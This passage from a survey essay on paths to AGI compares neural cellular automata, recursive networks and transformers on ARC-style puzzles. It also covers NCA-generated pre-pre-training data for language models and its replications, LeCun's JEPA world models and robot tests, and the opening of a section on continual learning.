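| LoopViT, small | 3.8 million | 60.1% | 80 |
| LoopViT, large | 18 million | 65.8% | 220 |

The small LoopViT is about the same size as the NCA, but it scored 11 points higher with a thirtieth of the computation. This is good evidence that long-range communication helps on ARC, where a rule may depend on the whole grid. Local processing also seems to help, because LoopViT did better with the 3 × 3 operation than with attention alone at every depth Shu and colleagues tested. Etcheverry and colleagues likewise suggest adding a few long-range connections to future NCAs. Local rules may therefore be most promising as one part of a network that also has attention.

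### CellARC, where a plain transformer won

If small recursive networks are better at reasoning in general, they should also do well on puzzles they weren't designed for. *CELLARC* (Lžičař, 2025) tests this with puzzles made from one-dimensional cellular automata, in which a hidden rule turns one row of digits into another. For example, the rule might add each digit to its two neighbours, treating the ends of the row as joined, and replace the digit with the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. This turns 0 1 2 0 1 into 2 0 0 0 1. The solver gets five examples and has to predict the result for a new row.

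The scores below are the share of digits each solver got right. The harder puzzles have more chaotic rules, and their examples give less information about the new row.

| Solver | Similar to training | Harder than training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, 10 million parameters | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| HRM | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| TRM | 48.7% | 26.4% |
| Always guess the most common digit | 50.4% | 28.2% |

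The transformer beat both recursive networks, HRM and TRM, which did no better than a solver that always guesses the most common digit. This result depends partly on the set-up, which gave every puzzle a learned label. When the networks had to read the five examples instead, all three scored about 51% on the familiar kind of puzzle, and HRM and TRM scored slightly higher than the transformer on the harder ones. The recursive networks' advantage on Sudoku and ARC did not carry over in either set-up.

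NCAs did worst of all, although cellular automata had generated the puzzles. The larger versions ran out of memory, and the small one got fewer than 25% of the digits right, which is worse than random guessing. According to Lžičař, this is because NCAs are good at running a fixed rule, while CellARC requires a solver to infer a new rule for each puzzle. This matters for AGI because adapting to an unfamiliar task means working out its rule. Google's NCAs may have avoided the problem on ARC only because they were trained on each task before attempting it.

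GPT-5 scored 62.3% and 48.1% on samples of 100 puzzles from each set. The transformer scored 28.1% on the same harder puzzles. GPT-5 had no special training for the test, so its lead probably comes from its broad pre-training, which none of the small networks had.

### What follows for AGI

The most important result here is that the NCAs can handle much larger problems than those they were trained on. A system that learns from small examples and then works reliably at 500 times the size has learned a procedure, whereas current language models often fail when a task is longer than those they were trained on. But the team has shown this only for mazes, where a local rule is enough. Their Sudoku NCAs generalised to harder boards, not larger ones, and the pixel version generalised poorly even to those. A language model can also handle larger mazes by writing an ordinary search program, which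 would solve a maze of any size.

Parameter counts make the small networks look more efficient than they are. A language model's parameters also hold vocabulary, facts and skills in thousands of subjects, and an NCA for mazes needs none of that. A reader of *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a 2025 forum post about HRM, compared HRM with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. A Go-only version of AlphaZero has roughly as many parameters as HRM, and nobody concludes that 27 million parameters are nearly enough for general intelligence.

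Google's NCAs are also specialised, because the team trained a separate one for each kind of puzzle, with its own settings and sometimes its own way of reading neighbours. All the puzzles came as grids, where the layout already determines which pieces of information belong next to each other. It is much less clear what a cell's neighbours should be in a legal argument or a business plan.

Training is another obstacle. A trained NCA works locally, but training it requires tracing errors back across the whole grid. The brain-like hardware that NCA researchers hope for could therefore run these networks but not train them in the same way. Etcheverry and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest looking for local learning rules.

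None of this shows that current approaches are insufficient. Reasoning models score above 90% on ARC-AGI-1, and Google's paper argues for NCAs mostly on the basis of future low-power hardware. One of its co-authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, already considered LLMs to be AGI in 2023, so researchers can be interested in NCAs without doubting LLMs.

The biggest gap is language. In the summer of 2025, the forum post's author gave a 75% chance that a model from HRM's line of research, or one inspired by it, would match GPT-4's language ability by February 2026 with at most a tenth of the parameters. After ARC Prize published its analysis of HRM, the author considered this less likely but still thought the research could prove useful in unexpected ways. Three months after the deadline, *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) described the original HRM as a task-specific system that could not generate open-ended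 text. The paper was only beginning to explore whether HRM's kind of recurrence would help a small language model.

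## Neural cellular automata as training data for language models

The small networks in the previous section could not handle language, but NCAs might still help a language model learn it. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary transformer first on data generated by NCAs, then on text in the usual way. They call the extra stage pre-pre-training, and report that a small amount of it makes later training on text faster and more effective. If they are right, NCAs could improve the current approach without replacing any part of it.

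### Why train on data that means nothing

Part of the motivation is a possible shortage of text. The 2022 scaling law implies that continued progress needs far more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Lee and colleagues cite a forecast that it will nearly run out by 2028. Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text, but further passes quickly became less useful.

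The hypothesis behind the NCA work is that text is good training data mainly because of its structure, not its meaning. To predict the next line of a proof or a recipe, a model has to keep track of what came earlier and work out what pattern it follows. Meaningless data with rich enough patterns might teach a model to do the same, and a computer can generate as much of it as needed. Lee and colleagues hope to eventually do all pre-training on synthetic data and then teach the model meaning from a small, carefully chosen set of texts. They think this would also avoid some of the human biases in text and help separate reasoning from knowledge.

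*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) argues that valuable data needs structure more than information. Running a program on data cannot add information to it, but it can add structure. A string of random characters, for example, is full of information but contains nothing to learn. If a randomly initialised neural network processes the string, some information may be lost, but the output contains patterns that another model can learn to predict. Bloem trained a transformer on such data and tested it on six simple datasets it had not been trained on. It predicted all of them better than chance, and larger models did better.

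Elementary cellular automata are another source of structured training data. Their cells form a single row, and each cell is 0 or 1. A cell and its two neighbours have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule sets the cell's next state for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each on a single rule. They then froze the trained layers, added new input and output layers, and taught the models to solve simple ARC-style puzzles and predict the moves of strong chess players.

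Models trained on complex rules generally learned the puzzles sooner and predicted chess moves better than models trained on uniform or repetitive rules. Some chaotic rules gave poor results, apparently because they were too close to random. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". This goes well beyond their evidence. Nearly all the models eventually mastered the puzzles, so complex data sped up learning on those tasks without adding a new ability.

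### From random rules to tokens

The NCAs in earlier sections had trained rules, but Lee and colleagues use random, untrained ones. For each sequence, their program fills a 12 × 12 grid with random states from 0 to 9 and creates a small new network with roughly 600 random weights. The network uses the 3 × 3 block around each cell to set that cell's next state. The edges wrap around, so every cell has eight neighbours.

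Many random rules produce grids that soon freeze or repeat. To remove these, the program compresses each sequence with gzip, a common file-compression tool, and keeps it only if it stays above half its original size. Repetitive sequences shrink to far less than half.

The transformer needs tokens, so the program cuts each grid into 2 × 2 patches. A patch has four cells with ten possible states each, which gives 10,000 possible patches, and each becomes one token. If the cells are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, then

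$$\text{token} = a + 10b + 100c + 1000d$$

A patch with 3 and 0 above 7 and 1 is therefore token 1,703. Each grid takes 38 tokens, one for each of its 36 patches plus a start marker and an end marker. The largest model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, each long enough to hold 53 complete grids. The full set of 164 million tokens would make about 80,000 such sequences, each with its own rule. An ordinary processor can generate all this data within minutes.

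### What the model has to work out

The first grid is random, so the model cannot predict it. From the second grid on, nearly everything follows from the grid before, but the model is not given the rule. It has to infer the rule from the changes so far and apply it to the current grid. For example, if a 3 surrounded by zeros has already turned into a 7, the model can predict that another 3 surrounded by zeros will do the same.

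A simple lookup table would rarely be enough, because a 3 × 3 block of ten-state cells has a billion possible arrangements and 53 grids show only 7,488 cell updates. To predict the update for an unfamiliar arrangement, the model has to generalise from similar ones. Memorising rules from earlier sequences would not help much either, because each sequence has a new rule.

The model also has to use the right earlier tokens. A patch's next state depends on the 4 × 4 block of cells around it, which spans nine patches of the previous grid. For a patch away from the edges, those nine lie between 31 and 45 tokens back. Predicting the next token from the last few works fairly well in ordinary text but is of little use here.

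### Results on text, mathematics and code

After this stage, Lee and colleagues replaced the layers that handle particular tokens, because text has a different vocabulary, and kept the rest of the model as the starting point for ordinary pre-training. In models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, they compared NCA data with sequences of matched brackets, web text from C4, educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, and no pre-pre-training.

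The table gives results for models with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Later training data | None | NCA | Brackets | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 | 14.66 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 | 8.16 |
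| CodeParrot (program code) | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

On web pages, the NCA stage cut perplexity by 5.7%, a drop of about 0.06 in the loss. The scaling law gives roughly the same gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, although losses on different texts are not strictly comparable. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so even a small improvement can equal the effect of training on much more text. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and with the NCA stage it reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times sooner. By that measure, 164 million tokens of automata saved about 37 billion tokens of text.

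It is unclear whether the benefit grows with model size. On FineWeb-Edu, the improvement in perplexity rose from 4% at 1.6 billion parameters to 6% at 3 billion. On OpenWebText, it fell from 8.6% at 400 million parameters to 5.8% at 3 billion.

Most surprisingly, training first on automata worked better than training first on real text, even when the text had ten times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues suggest that early training on text teaches mostly shallow local patterns, while every NCA sequence requires the model to infer a rule. But the comparison may be unfair to text. Like most researchers in this area, Lee and colleagues treated the two stages as separate training runs and reset the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, in between. When Stern and colleagues used C4 as the first stage, resetting the optimiser made the final result worse, so they trained on text in one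 continuous run instead.

The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. After further training on GSM8K's school-level word problems, the NCA model solved 37.9% within 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% for the ordinary model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the NCA model showed no significant gain and scored slightly lower than the ordinary model at 32 attempts. On MBPP, another programming test, it solved 21.5% within 32 attempts, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary model.

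The largest gain was on BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. With four attempts, the NCA model scored 36.5% and the ordinary model 25.9%, but with one attempt they were about equal. The gain may come only from more varied answers, which help on multiple-choice questions with several attempts, although Lee and colleagues adjusted the scores for random guessing.

### Attention, complexity and what carries over

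To find out which parts of the model were responsible for the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset different layers to random values before training on text. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most. Resetting the layers that process each position separately made little difference for code and helped for web text.

They also looked for induction heads, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". NCA-trained models had 22 times as many induction heads as untrained models. However, untrained models are a weak baseline, and training on text also produces induction heads.

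Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, reached a partly different conclusion. They generated data with other simple algorithms, such as removing duplicates from a list, and found that attention layers mattered most for pure code but the other layers mattered more for natural language. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters improved when 0.1% to 0.3% of their data came from such algorithms. They too report needing much less text, with models reaching the same loss on C4 using 55% of it.

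The best NCA data depended on what the model was trained on next. The most complex rules, whose sequences compressed to more than 50% of their original size, worked best for web text, while simpler rules that compressed to between 30% and 40% worked best for code. This roughly matches the data itself, since the web text compressed to 60–70% and the code to 32%. NCA data can be generated without limit, but nobody yet knows how to make an unlimited amount of it useful. With ten or fifteen cell states, the benefit peaked at a moderate number of tokens, though with two states it kept growing.

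### The gain depends on the baseline

The most serious criticism came in October 2026, when Stern and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model. With the original settings, NCA data still improved perplexity, but by 5.4% rather than the 8.6% in the original paper. They then made the random starting values of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) about 50 times smaller. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of NCA data disappeared.

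Lee and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for each method and shown that two other ways of choosing the starting weights did not reproduce the benefit. But those controls evidently did not include a simple change that helped more than the automata data. Stern and colleagues did not retune the amount of NCA data for the new settings, so this experiment alone does not rule out a smaller gain from that data.

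Their other experiments make a large gain unlikely, at least below a billion parameters. When they fixed total compute, so that any spent on synthetic data came out of the budget for text, NCA data never gave a lower loss than text alone. This was true even in the kind of shortage synthetic data is supposed to relieve, with only 100 million tokens of text, where the alternative was to train on the same text repeatedly. NCA data also didn't help an 881-million-parameter model with a budget of 50 billion tokens.

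NCA data helped when added to a very small amount of text. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly how much language a person may learn from, models trained with NCA data outperformed the best ordinary model. By a billion tokens, the benefit was gone. The method may therefore be more useful for languages with little written text than for leading models.

Stern and colleagues also found that models quickly lost their skill at predicting automata once training on text began. A model could forget the automata and still keep the general habits it learned from them, but models also forgot program code, which shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary text. Mixing synthetic data into every batch prevented the forgetting but did not clearly improve the model's predictions of text.

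A smaller independent study, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It trained models first on music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or one-dimensional cellular automata, and then on Chinese, Dutch and English. Automata with 16 states lowered the loss on language but did not consistently improve results on language tests. Extra English text worked much better than any of the other data.

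Random variation is another problem. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested bracket sequences with six languages. Many set-ups helped in some runs and hurt in others when only the random seed changed. Their study did not include NCAs, and Lee and colleagues did at least repeat their main comparisons with four seeds.

### Larger models and the role of retrieval

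The largest independent test is more favourable. For *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens from each of four mixtures of text. NCA data raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.2 points, from 49.4%, and helped with three of the four mixtures. Bracket sequences raised the average about as much, while a task of removing duplicates lowered it by 7.2 points.

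Yamaguchi and colleagues think the difference lies in retrieval. A model must find the matching cells in the previous grid to predict an automaton, and must find the opening bracket to close a pair, but it only has to remember which tokens have appeared to remove duplicates. Consistent with this, training on either NCA data or brackets made models better at repeating a list of words from earlier in a text. However, Jiang and colleagues found that removing duplicates helped their models, so either the explanation is incomplete or the result depends heavily on how the task is set up.

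The longest and largest runs used only bracket data. For models with 3 billion parameters, the benefit lasted through 100 billion tokens of text, and for those with 7 billion it was smaller but still positive. Whether NCA data would have the same effect is unknown.

These results do not directly contradict those of Stern and colleagues, who used smaller models and mostly measured how well they predicted text. A model could become better at finding things in a long passage with hardly any change in its average loss. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights, and each NCA result comes from a single run. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter comparison with several seeds and a well-tuned ordinary model would be the most direct way to resolve the disagreement.

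### Could synthetic data replace text?

If the benefit is real, it counts in favour of current methods. The model is still a transformer that learns by predicting the next token, and the automata only supply training data. More efficient pre-training would make it easier to reach AGI by scaling, if scaling is enough, but it would not by itself fix weaknesses such as the lack of long-term memory. The success of NCA data is also very weak evidence about whether NCAs would make a good substrate for intelligence, because training on brackets works about as well and nobody proposes brackets as such a substrate.

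The evidence also comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 330 times as much compute as the largest NCA experiment, by the usual estimate of 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens). Leading developers have other ways to deal with a shortage of text, such as reinforcement learning.

A method that replaced most training text would matter much more than a short warm-up. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) took a step toward this in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by training two models together with no natural data. One model writes small programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward when the second learns something from these programs that builds on what it learned recently. The programs can change as the second model improves, so researchers do not have to choose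 the right complexity in advance.

The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more compute, although it had never trained on any of them. Improvement was much slower with programs sampled at random from a fixed distribution. The researchers used natural text and DNA to choose some of the training settings, so the process was not fully independent of real data.

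Cowsik and colleagues hope such training will teach general patterns such as copying and recursion, as distinct from the particular facts in any one dataset. Automata and random programs don't contain the boiling point of water or the rules of French grammar, so a model trained on them would still have to learn about the world from other data. It is not yet clear how much less text it would need.

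## World models: Yann LeCun's case against language models

Most developers rely mainly on text to teach a model about the world. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks text can never be enough. He wants AI to use video and other sensor data to learn world models, which predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Dina (2026) recounts in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), to build world models. If he is right, no amount of scaling will bring LLMs to human-level intelligence.

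### Why LeCun thinks language is the easy part

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI教父杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). In his view, predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but most real-world information is much harder to predict.

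LeCun's evidence is what machines still cannot do. He gave several examples at a computer vision conference in September, according to 雷峰网's Chinese transcript, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time someone asks. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, mostly without crashing. Developers have billions of hours of driving data, including the actions of expert drivers, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The cars that come closest depend on a lot of hand engineering.

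These gaps are real, but predictability is a doubtful explanation for them. Nobody could have predicted the new construction in the Unique Games proof, and an AI model found it. Practice is also easier in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A robot has to practise in real time, and someone may have to judge the result and clean up after a failed attempt. Part of the gap could therefore come from the difficulty of getting feedback on physical tasks.

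The driving comparison also leaves out the 17 years of seeing and moving that a teenager has had before the first lesson. LeCun would agree that this experience matters, because he wants to give machines a similar background before they learn any particular task. He and LLM developers disagree about what that background should be.

### Comparing a language model's data with a child's

LeCun also makes a numerical argument, set out in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, almost all the public text on the internet, at about three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and if each fibre carries one byte per second, they deliver 2 megabytes per second.

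$$\text{LLM: } (20 \text{ to } 30)\times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60 \text{ to } 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

$$\text{Child: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \text{ megabytes} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

LeCun estimates that a small child has already taken in about 100 terabytes of data by sight, roughly as much as the largest models get from text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

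The totals are about right, but they do not support the conclusion, because byte counts are a poor measure of how much there is to learn from either source. An hour of looking at a bedroom wall delivers 7.2 gigabytes, about as much as 10,000 books, and teaches a child almost nothing after the first minute. Repetition still has some value, because a learner needs regular patterns to find.

People blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument, because they get none of those 115 terabytes and still become generally intelligent. They learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement, so intelligence may still need some contact with the world, but their case contradicts the idea that it needs a huge amount of visual data.

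The argument also applies only to models trained purely on text, and leading models train on images and video too. It also partly conflicts with LeCun's point about learning speed. If a child has taken in as much data as an LLM by the age of four, then children need less data than LLMs only when learning new tasks.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun objects to the data current models use, and he also thinks most of them learn from video in the wrong way, by trying to generate it. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

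A JEPA has two main parts. The encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. The predictor takes this representation and predicts another one. In some versions it predicts the representation of a hidden part of the video. In versions for robots, it also receives an action and predicts the representation of the next frame. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the training loss for this kind, which in slightly simplified form is

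$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert P(E(o_k), a_k) - E(o_{k+1})\rVert^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

Here o_k is the current observation, a_k the action, E the encoder and P the predictor. The first term is the gap between the predicted representation and the encoder's representation of the next observation.

The second term is there because the first has a useless solution. If the encoder turned every frame into the same numbers, say (0, 0), the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to self-driving cars, calls this representation collapse. R(E) penalises it by pushing the representations of different frames apart. Other versions avoid collapse by using a pretrained encoder, or by taking the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

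To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted results are close to it. Suppose each representation had only two numbers, with the current frame at (0, 0) and the goal at (3, 1). If the predictor outputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for three possible actions, their total differences from the goal are 3, 3 and 2. The system takes the third action, looks at the new frame and plans again. In practice, it tries hundreds of random actions, keeps the best, samples new ones near them and repeats this several times.

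A generative model would have to predict the full next frame. LeCun points out that when a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether someone is about to walk in, which the current frame does not show. A JEPA can discard such details and keep the predictable ones, such as the path of a moving ball. Text is less of a problem because a model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, whereas nobody can list every possible video frame. AMI Labs accordingly calls generative training "astonishingly successful" for language and limits its criticism to sensor data.

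However, ignoring hard-to-predict events is risky when those events matter. A driver cannot predict whether a child will run into the road, but should still plan for the possibility. The usual JEPA predictor gives a single prediction without probabilities. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that represents several possible futures, but researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

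### V-JEPA 2 and the first robot tests

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of the idea in *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta project that included LeCun. They first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. The robot videos had no labels showing what the task was or whether the arm succeeded.

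The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded demonstrations, and in one laboratory with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2, same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
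| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2 was also about 150 times faster than Cosmos per candidate action. It compared 800 candidates at a time and took 16 seconds to choose one, while Cosmos compared 80 and took four minutes. This difference supports LeCun's claim that generating every pixel is a wasteful way to plan.

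The robots had a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. This may be why V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, which is supposedly simpler. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Assran and colleagues say theirs was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a team that specialised in it might get better results from it.

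The amount of training video is a problem for LeCun's data argument. The system trained on a million hours, about 62 times as long as the four-year-old in his argument has been awake, yet it often failed to pick up a box. Current systems therefore lack more than just hours of video.

### Larger models and longer plans in 2026

The strongest robot results for JEPA in 2026 come from Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, another project led from Meta. They kept the encoder fixed and trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell with training compute C according to

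$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where E is the error that remains however much compute they use, and the other letters are constants. This resembles the scaling law for language models, except that the exponent changes as compute grows. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the two larger ones. The fit also suggests that the models are already close to the lowest error they can reach with the current data and training method.

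As compute increased, the models in simulation first learned to reach a position, then to move while holding an object, then to go around an obstacle, and finally to push an object towards a target. Going around an obstacle improved reliably with compute only after Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

They then tested the models on a real arm, giving each only one picture of the finished task. For context, they also ran two vision-language-action models, π0-FAST and π0.5, which took written instructions. Such models usually start from an LLM that can also process images, and they learn to output a robot's movements by imitating demonstrations.

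| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA did better at grasping and lifting, but the language-based models did better at pick and place, the hardest task. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the language-based models rarely saw words such as "lift" in their robot training data, which consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks. If so, more varied demonstrations might fix some of their failures. RoboJEPA's 27% isn't directly comparable to V-JEPA 2's 80%, because V-JEPA 2 had pictures of the intermediate stages.

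Long tasks are difficult for JEPAs because small prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. *LeWAM* (2026) addresses this by training one model to both suggest actions and predict their results, so the search for a plan starts from sensible options. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised planning success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve touching objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

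### What AMI Labs has published

AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its research record is short. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) notes that most earlier papers by its staff were still tied to previous employers such as Meta. The newsletter counts RoboJEPA among AMI's results, but the paper lists Meta and several academic institutions as affiliations. Mahmoud Assran, one of the paper's senior authors, has since joined AMI.

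*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), the clearest example of AMI's own work, stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next level down. In a simulated maze, the lowest level tracks how a four-legged robot's legs are bent, while the highest keeps little more than the robot's position and the layout of the maze.

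Three levels raised success in the maze from 18% to 73% and used less computation for planning. A fourth level did not help further. On a block-pushing task, even three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. Looking further ahead helped in all four simulated environments, but giving each level its own kind of representation made a large difference only in the maze. Zhang and colleagues also trained the system on videos of real robots, but checked its plans against recordings and did not run them on a robot.

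LeCun and his colleague Randall Balestriero published a broader comparison with LLMs at the end of October. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that they say they have shown that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. This would be good evidence that size is no substitute for the right training, but it would not show that the small model can do the LLM's other work.

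### Generative world models and robots built on language models

Other companies are pursuing the generative approach that LeCun rejects. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others, released Atlas, a model that generates and reconstructs virtual worlds. World Labs' *Research & Insights* also lists work on using such worlds to train robots. This use differs from V-JEPA 2's because a robot can practice in a generated world even if that world is too slow to consult before every movement.

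There is some evidence that the approach works. Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026) says that Runway, a company that makes video generators, found a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real results for eight robot-control systems. The sample is small, but a simulator that ranks such systems correctly is useful. However, the same report says that no model scored above 52% on What-If World, a 2026 test of cause and effect, so a realistic video may still show the wrong consequences of an action.

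Some researchers combine JEPAs with language models. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to a language-based robot model, and success rose by about 7% on two sets of simulated tasks. On a real task, picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate, the combined model beat the original with a fifth as many demonstrations. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) had more mixed results. Its robot picked up a banana about half the time, no better than π0.5. But after a failed grasp, π0.5 did not open its hand and try again, while VLA-JEPA could, apparently because it was trained on videos of people doing this.

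Assran and colleagues had already connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM in 2025 and got some of the best scores for a model of its size on questions about videos. These combinations suggest that a JEPA could supplement current methods. LeCun presents it as a replacement, and at the September conference he advised researchers to stop working on LLMs. The two approaches also have more in common than that advice implies. RoboJEPA is a transformer that improves predictably with compute, so it differs from an LLM mainly in what it learns to predict.

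### Whether AGI needs a body

Even if LeCun is right about robots, LLMs might still reach AGI, because most definitions of AGI concern cognitive work. A system that could do the work of lawyers, programmers and scientists would meet many of them even if it could not load a dishwasher.

LeCun argues that "general" is the wrong goal. In his September talk, he said that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that each person is good at different things. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, considers whether humans are truly general. It proposes aiming for AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and also fill gaps in human ability.

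This objection to the word is fair, but it applies less to the definitions, because they compare AI with people and none requires a system to solve every possible problem. A system that could learn anything important would also be general in the ordinary sense. But the proposal does change what counts, because cooking, nursing and building are important, and an AI that could never learn them would fall short.

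LeCun's definition of intelligence also emphasizes learning, as Chollet's does. He judges a system by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range of them it can learn quickly. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's skill at learning the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 is a problem for his case against language models. He could reply that a game on a small grid is much more orderly than a kitchen. But no JEPA has learned to clear a table as quickly as a ten-year-old either, and in RoboJEPA's tests on a real robot arm, the largest model lifted an object only half the time.

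## Continual learning: whether a model must keep learning after training

LeCun judges a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, but a typical language model learns nothing lasting after its release. What a user teaches it in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment, in a way that lasts and doesn't destroy what the model already knew. Some researchers consider it essential for AGI, while others expect long contexts, written notes and frequent retraining to serve the same purpose.

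### A correction that has to last for months

A language model holds information in its weights and its context window. The weights contain what it learned from its training data and stay fixed while people use it. The context window contains the current session, including instructions, documents and everything written so far. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that a few examples in the window can teach a model a new notation or writing style, but that nothing passes from the window to the weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

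Suppose an assistant answers emails for a company that makes lamps. One Monday in January, it offers a shop a refund, and the owner corrects it because shops have a contract that gives them a replacement instead. The assistant gets this right as long as the correction is in its context window. If it runs as one continuous session and handles 50,000 tokens a day, a million-token window is full after 20 working days, and the correction is gone by the end of February.

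A written note would last longer, but the software has to find it. In June, a customer might email to say that half the lamps for "our window display" arrived cracked and ask for the money back. The software would have to find the note even though the email doesn't use the words "shop" or "refund", and the assistant would have to realise that someone with a window display probably runs a shop. An employee with six months' experience might recognise the customer's name.

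The alternative is to change the weights, so that the model acts on the correction without looking anything up. But the model could learn too much from one example and start refusing refunds to everyone, or it could get worse at tasks unrelated to refunds.

### Why further training erases old skills

Researchers call the loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many different things. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two weights:

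$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

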